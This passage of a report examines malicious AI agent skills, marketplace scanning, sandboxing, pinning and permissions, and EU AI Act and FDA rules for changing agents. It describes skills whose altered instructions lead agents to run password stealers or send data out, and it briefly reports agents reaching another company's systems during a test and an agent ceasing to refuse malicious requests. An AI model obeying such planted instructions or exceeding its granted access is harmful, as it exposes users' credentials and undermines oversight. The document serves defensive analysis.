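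The ClawHavoc skills were advertised as tools for things like summarizing YouTube videos and tracking cryptocurrency. According to their documentation, users first had to install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Koi sells protection against this kind of attack, but academic work supports its description. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and two researchers reviewed each one. Of these skills, 607 (86.3%) required a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection. The team began with skills that others had already flagged, so the collection confirms the pattern but doesn't show how common malicious skills are.

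### How common are malicious skills?

Estimates of the share of malicious skills vary by a factor of about 100. Unit 42 cites one from the security company Bitdefender, which reported malware in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 cases on ClawHub. Guo and colleagues attribute that count to another security company, Snyk, and give the total as 3,984 skills. The only academic count in this comparison is by Liu and colleagues, who examined two other registries:

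| Source | Where and when | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, early 2026 | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

The two studies covered different marketplaces and used different standards of proof. Snyk's researchers didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, and they counted copies of the same skill separately. Liu and colleagues searched for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates, then counted a skill only if it did something suspicious when they ran it and two reviewers agreed it was malicious. The registries later removed all 157 confirmed skills.

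The 0.16% figure is a lower bound, and the true share of malicious skills on these registries could be well above it. In a sample of 413 rejected candidates, 1.9% were attacks the researchers had missed, which suggests about 80 more overall. Another 93.2% contained triggers that never fired during the one-minute test, and the paper doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm.

Much higher figures often include skills that may not be malicious. For example, *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, but a vulnerability may be an honest mistake.

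### The skills.sh campaign

The next large case began on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an account that copied all of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July 2026 and published it under a similar name. The skills first appeared on skills.sh three days later as unchanged copies of the real ones. On 11 July, the attacker changed their installation instructions so that an agent following them would run a program that stole passwords and access keys.

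That day, the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list. They stayed up until 2 August, when Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code-hosting site GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the removal didn't delete copies people had already installed, so users have to remove those themselves.

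By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. Zenity, a security vendor, doesn't know how many people account for these installs. Several of the skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, which could mean that the same users or automated systems installed the whole set. An installed copy did harm only if the agent followed the altered instructions.

The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, which allows a rare comparison between skills and packages. Other researchers spotted one package in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. The comparison covers only one attacker, and the packages weren't identical to the skills. PyPI recorded downloads until 26 July, so the packages may not have been removed as quickly as they were detected. Still, the difference suggests that package registries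 are monitored much better than skill marketplaces.

### What marketplaces check

ClawHub began scanning skills in February. According to PCQuest, it checks each upload with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many malware scanners. It puts a warning on suspicious skills, blocks downloads of those it identifies as malware, and keeps rescanning published skills. OpenClaw says this reduces risk but doesn't claim it guarantees safety.

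By November, skills.sh was also displaying scan results. But Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) reports that a malicious copy of a Claude Code extension had favourable results from three scanners. The copy was part of TrojanPony, a campaign that had been running since July, according to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*. The security company AIR documented the campaign on 26 November, and the copy was still listed three days later. AIR found 487 repositories containing the malware, but that figure doesn't measure how many computers the malware infected.

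Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated and verified by running them, and on 4,000 popular skills that they assumed were harmless. Five of the results were:

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Real-world cases detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | at least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
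| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

The second figure for Sentry is calculated from the paper's results for four types of attack. VirusTotal does much better on the 703 real cases because most of them deliver malware of a kind it recognises. Its very low rate of false alarms is less impressive than it looks, because the harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's own screening, which uses VirusTotal.

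The scanners that detect the most also flag many useful skills, because honest skills install programs, run commands and ask for access keys too. How much this matters depends on how common malicious skills are. If a share $m$ of skills is malicious, and a scanner flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the probability that a flagged skill is malicious is

$$\frac{dm}{dm+f(1-m)}.$$

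If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub, about 36% of the skills that Sentry flagged would be malicious. That share would fall below 1% if only 0.16% of skills were malicious, as Liu and colleagues found. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would then remove about 150 skills for each malicious one, and reviewing every flagged skill by hand would take a lot of work.

Checks at installation miss many malicious skills, and even a perfect check would apply only to the files it examined. A scan of the Paperclip skills on 5 July could correctly have found nothing wrong, but that result would no longer have held six days later. Rescanning shortens the period in which an altered skill can spread, but an agent that loads the skill before the next scan is still exposed.

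### Running a skill in isolation

A more reliable way to assess a skill is to run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes SkillDetonate, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. SkillDetonate has an agent run the skill and records which files the skill reads, which programs it starts and what it sends over the network. It also marks sensitive data and tracks where that data goes. This can reveal that a skill reads a password and sends the password to an unknown address, even if the skill's text looks harmless.

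SkillDetonate detected 97% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark and flagged about 2% of the harmless skills. It detected 87% of real malicious skills. If the 2% false-alarm rate also holds for real skills, about 85% of the skills it flagged would be malicious at the prevalence Koi reported, and about 6.5% at the prevalence Liu and colleagues reported. It would still raise many false alarms in a large registry, but about a tenth as many per malicious skill as Sentry.

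Each test takes about two and a half minutes. Guo and colleagues report that major platforms receive more than 500 new skills a day. One machine could test 500 skills in about 21 hours. A marketplace could therefore manage the workload, although it would have to repeat the test whenever a skill changed.

The main weakness of testing a skill on an isolated machine is that the test reveals only what the skill does during the test. The agent may never reach the harmful step, which is the main reason SkillDetonate misses real cases. The machine also shouldn't hold real passwords or customer records, so a skill that needs an actual account may not work properly there.

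The study by Liu and colleagues suggests that people still have to interpret the results of running suspicious skills. The team ran 4,287 candidates in isolation with fake credentials, and 762 did something that looked dangerous. Reviewers confirmed only 157 of these as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools such as password managers and security testing programs. The team reports a precision of 99.6% for its combined process, but its count of false alarms implies at most 98%. An average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five test rounds makes three in total, against at most 150 correct detections.

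### Signed and fixed versions

A digital signature lets a harness verify who published a skill and that nobody else has changed it since. This protects users if somebody tampers with an honest author's skill. It wouldn't have stopped the skills.sh campaign, because the attacker controlled the copied project and could have signed the altered files. A signature would have helped only users who noticed that the signer wasn't Paperclip's real developer.

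Fixing the version addresses later changes more directly. After somebody reviews a skill, the harness stores its hash $H$, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the files changes. It then loads the skill only if

$$H(\text{current files})=H(\text{reviewed files}).$$

A company that had reviewed the 5 July version of the Paperclip skills and pinned it would have kept loading the harmless instructions. ClawHub already has part of what pinning requires, because it computes a fingerprint of each upload to look up earlier scan results.

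Neither measure has a detection rate, because neither judges whether a skill is harmful. If the first version is malicious, locking the skill to that version keeps the malicious content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor OX Security found 82% of a group of suspicious components, apparently MCP servers, to be malicious in the first version OX saw. The fingerprint also doesn't cover anything the skill tells the agent to download later.

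A skill fixed at one version no longer updates itself, so someone has to review each new version. Until they do, the agent may follow a procedure for a tool that no longer exists, as in Δτ-Bench. Reviewing a handful of skills is a modest amount of work, but reviewing hundreds would be hard.

### Permissions and least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. It limits the damage from a malicious skill even if every earlier check has failed. Suppose an office agent needs only to read one folder of invoices, edit one spreadsheet and email the accounts department. If the operating system blocks all other files and network addresses, a malicious skill can't read the passwords stored elsewhere on the computer.

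A skill could also declare the permissions it needs, such as read access to the invoice folder and no network access, and the harness could enforce them. The declaration would be useful even without enforcement, because a calculator skill that declares a need for network access should make people suspicious. Enforcement has to be in the harness's code, because an agent that is only instructed to stay within its permissions might instead follow conflicting instructions from the skill's author.

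Enforcing permissions for each skill separately is hard because the agent reads all the skills it loads into the same context. Suppose an invoice skill is allowed to read financial files and a news skill is allowed to use the web. If the agent has both sets of permissions at once, instructions in the news skill could lead it to send the financial files out, which neither skill has permission to do alone. If the agent has only the permissions that both skills share, neither will work. A harness could avoid both problems by running each skill in a separate session and passing only the results between them, but this would require extra model calls and lose some context.

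Some attacks need only the access an agent's task requires. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found that 44% of the suspicious skills it flagged contained instructions to send data out. An office agent that can email anyone could follow such an instruction without exceeding its permissions. Restricting `send_email` to the accounts department would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't ask a supplier for a readable copy of an invoice.

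Tighter restrictions may also make an agent less successful, as they did in *Is Bash All You Need?* But that experiment didn't test permissions for individual skills, and restrictions closely fitted to the task might reduce success much less.

Companies can also reduce the risk by installing fewer skills from strangers. They may not lose much, since general-purpose public skills barely helped agents with the SkillsBench tasks. For work that comes up often, a company may do better to write or carefully review a few skills of its own.

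## Approval rules for systems that change after approval

A scan of a skill covers only the files it examined. Similarly, a safety test covers only one combination of model, tools, skills and harness, and its result may not hold once any of these changes. The European Union's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration both let developers clear some changes in advance. This works fairly well for a tool the developer already has in mind, but much less well for one the agent writes itself.

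### What a test result covers

Ten optional tools can be on or off in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. If a safety test has 500 cases, testing every combination takes 512,000 runs, and an eleventh tool doubles that. Developers therefore test a few combinations and assume the others behave similarly. This assumption is risky because changing only the harness substantially changed scores on ARC-AGI-3, and SE-Agent often stopped refusing malicious requests once it had notes from harmless work.

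In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company, during a test. An agent's capabilities in a test can therefore differ from those its developer declared.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on risk management, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. After a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

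Article 3(23) of the Act defines the term, and Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, separates the definition into its parts. For a change made after the system goes on the market, it amounts to

$$M=\neg F\land(C\lor P).$$

A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. On this wording, a planned change doesn't count, even if it is large.

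For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, exempts changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and says that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

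The recital calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, while the definition applies when a change does affect it. This difference matters for agents because almost any new tool may affect an agent's accuracy, but only testing can show whether it does. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but can't override them, so the definition's narrower wording should prevail, although a cautious provider might follow the recital.

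A new assessment doesn't always require repeating every test. Schnurr points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. It's fairly clear that new buttons in a lift don't affect its brakes, but such effects are harder to rule out in an agent. One model chooses among all the agent's tools, so a new tool can affect how it uses the old ones, as happened with some models in ComplexMCP.

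### The FDA's change control plan

The FDA handles planned changes to medical software through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assess their impact. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA first issued this guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

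The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, which must list the planned changes and commit the manufacturer to a way of checking each one. The EU definition depends only on whether the change was foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, although a good assessment would include such checks. Under the AI Act, an outside body may assess a medical device, but providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves. These providers both write the list of planned changes and judge whether a later change is on it.

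Schnurr notes that this lets providers choose how broad to make the first assessment, since a broader one takes more work but leaves fewer later changes to reassess. The Act doesn't say how specific the plan has to be. If "any tool on the hospital's MCP server" were specific enough, the provider could add almost any tool without a new assessment.

### A hospital scheduling agent gains three tools

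A scheduling agent that only fits operations into free rooms would probably need no approval in the European Union or the US, so neither set of rules would restrict the tools it gains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, explains that software intended solely for service efficiency or automation has no safety function. US law excludes software for administrative tasks, such as keeping appointment schedules, from the definition of a medical device.

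Suppose instead that the agent reads referral letters and ranks patients by clinical urgency, and that both the EU and the US treat it as a medical device requiring outside review. It would stay in the EU's high-risk category even if a nurse approved every booking. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect the classification.

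The agent starts with tools for reading referrals, checking rooms and booking slots. The manufacturer's documents also describe a future tool for reading blood test results. Before switching that tool on, the manufacturer will run the agent on 500 past referrals and check that its rankings agree with clinicians' rankings at least as often as before.

The answer for the listed blood-test tool is largely clear under both texts. In the EU, adding it isn't a substantial modification, because the change was planned in the first assessment. In the US, adding it needs no new submission, provided the manufacturer follows the plan and the tool passes its test. Some risk remains even if the tool passes. If the agent ranks none of the 500 patients dangerously low, the true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6% (3 divided by 500, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit).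 In a hospital that schedules 20,000 operations a year, that would be about 120 patients a year.

The manufacturer then adds an unlisted tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the agent uses it to double-book slots. Because nobody planned this change, it meets the EU definition only if the tool affects compliance or changes the agent's purpose. The purpose is still scheduling. Compliance is harder to judge, because the predictions may be less accurate for some groups of patients, who would then get more of the double-booked slots. According to Schnurr, adding functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously may count. But the Act sets no threshold, and a tool that only reports which rooms are clean would probably not count.

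The FDA's plan doesn't cover the tool either, but that doesn't automatically mean a new submission is needed. The FDA's ordinary rules for device changes then apply, and for many devices the test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

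If the hospital rather than the manufacturer adds the tool, and the change is substantial, the AI Act makes the hospital the provider of the modified system, and the hospital must then arrange the new assessment. Its IT department could trigger these duties by connecting one more MCP server, possibly without realising it.

Finally, the agent notices that operations often overrun, so it writes a function that estimates their length from past records and saves it for later use. The EU definition covers any change to the system and doesn't require a person to have made it, so it includes changes the agent makes itself.

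The rule for systems that continue to learn might exempt the function. If the agent used to guess how long operations would take and now calculates this, it has arguably adapted how it carries out an existing task. However, the provider couldn't have determined the details of a function that didn't exist, but it could have set limits in advance, such as allowing only functions that read scheduling data and pass a fixed test. Schnurr argues that learned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which suggests that setting limits might be enough. Neither the article nor the recital specifies how tight those limits must be.

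It's also unclear whether the agent has changed at all. If the approved version had a code interpreter, the saved function was arguably in its capability set already. On that reading, an agent approved with an open shell would rarely need approval again, which would make the approval nearly meaningless. But if every saved function counted as a change, it would be odd for a throwaway script that did the same calculation to escape review.

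The FDA's approach runs into a similar difficulty, because a plan is supposed to describe the modifications. A plan that let the agent write any function it found useful would give the FDA very little to review. A manufacturer could instead describe one narrow class of functions and a test that each must pass. The test would also have to check for dangers that ordinary use doesn't reveal, like the flaw in the archive extractor from the misevolution experiments.

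### When another system changes

The scheduling agent can also become less reliable without gaining a tool. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk. Two others use the score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. Since the provider planned the update, it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores that differ from those in their tests, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

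An agent that ranked patients by this score would have the same problem. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as a single system when deciding whether they are high-risk. This would make it harder for a provider to avoid the rules by splitting up a system. It doesn't settle whether an update to one part is a substantial modification of the whole, or which of several vendors has to test the parts together.

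### The postponed dates

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards become available, although late standards were one reason for the delay. The regulation didn't change the definition of substantial modification.

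If the scheduling agent goes on sale before August 2028, it can stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly after that date. Adding a new tool could therefore bring it under those rules for the first time. The original Act treats a "significant change" as in substance the same as a substantial modification, but an older agent may never have had an AI Act assessment that could have covered the tool in advance. Its manufacturer has a reason to avoid changing the agent, even when a new tool would make it safer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

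The Commission may resolve some of these questions before then, because it must issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The guidelines were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He suggests that they include examples of what does and does not count as a substantial modification, as EU guidance on medical software already does. His paper is part of a project that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules and from narrow ones, though a list of examples would help a hospital as much as a large vendor.

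### Retesting general-purpose models

The model inside an agent often comes from another company, and the AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Under the code, developers of models that pose systemic risks are expected to update their safety report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because of a change such as access to additional tools. They are also expected to evaluate these models with tools and scaffolding similar to those the models will have in use. However, according to the amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of compliance with the Act.

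The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers an existing model if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys it means that earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. A new harness could be such a change, but OpenAI decides whether a change is significant, and it can rewrite the framework.

The model's developer may also know little about the tools that matter most. For example, OpenAI controls the tools it builds into Codex, but if a hospital connects an OpenAI model to its own booking system, OpenAI has little way of knowing how a double-booked slot affects patients. A retest by the developer therefore can't replace a test of the hospital's agent.

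### Classifying tools by what they can reach

A plan that covers future tools needs a way to describe them. One starting point is *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. One of its two classifications sorts tools by purpose. Some tools help a model perceive its environment, such as a search of an internal database. Others support its reasoning, such as a calculator, or let it act, for instance by running code or making a phone call.

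The other classification combines what the tools may do with whether the environment is trusted. NIST gives an example of an agent system for each combination:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieving documents | Using one application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

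A manufacturer could use these categories as an approval rule, although NIST doesn't propose them as one. A new tool would get a short test if it fell in a category the agent already uses, and a full assessment if it moved the agent into a new one. The tool for reading blood tests would stay in the "trusted, read only" category. A web search for surgical guidelines would move the agent into an untrusted environment, where a page might contain hidden instructions.

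This rule has a weakness: the missed-appointment tool also only reads trusted data, yet it can change which patients end up in double-booked slots. Classifying by purpose would help, since predicting a missed appointment is a kind of analysis and reading a blood test isn't. The workshop participants also suggested considering how severe the possible harms are and whether the actions are reversible. For example, a hospital can move a double-booked appointment but may not be able to undo the effect of a delayed operation.

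The manufacturer would also have to classify the agent as a whole, because tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination, as can the permissions of individual skills.

Classification by access is most useful for tools the agent writes. Nobody can list these tools in advance, but the manufacturer can decide what they can access. If the harness runs them in an isolated environment with read-only access to scheduling data, a faulty tool can still give a wrong estimate, but it can't directly cancel an operation or send out patient records. The manufacturer could test that restriction before approval and include it in the plan. It would still need to test how the agent uses the estimates, because the agent itself can book slots.
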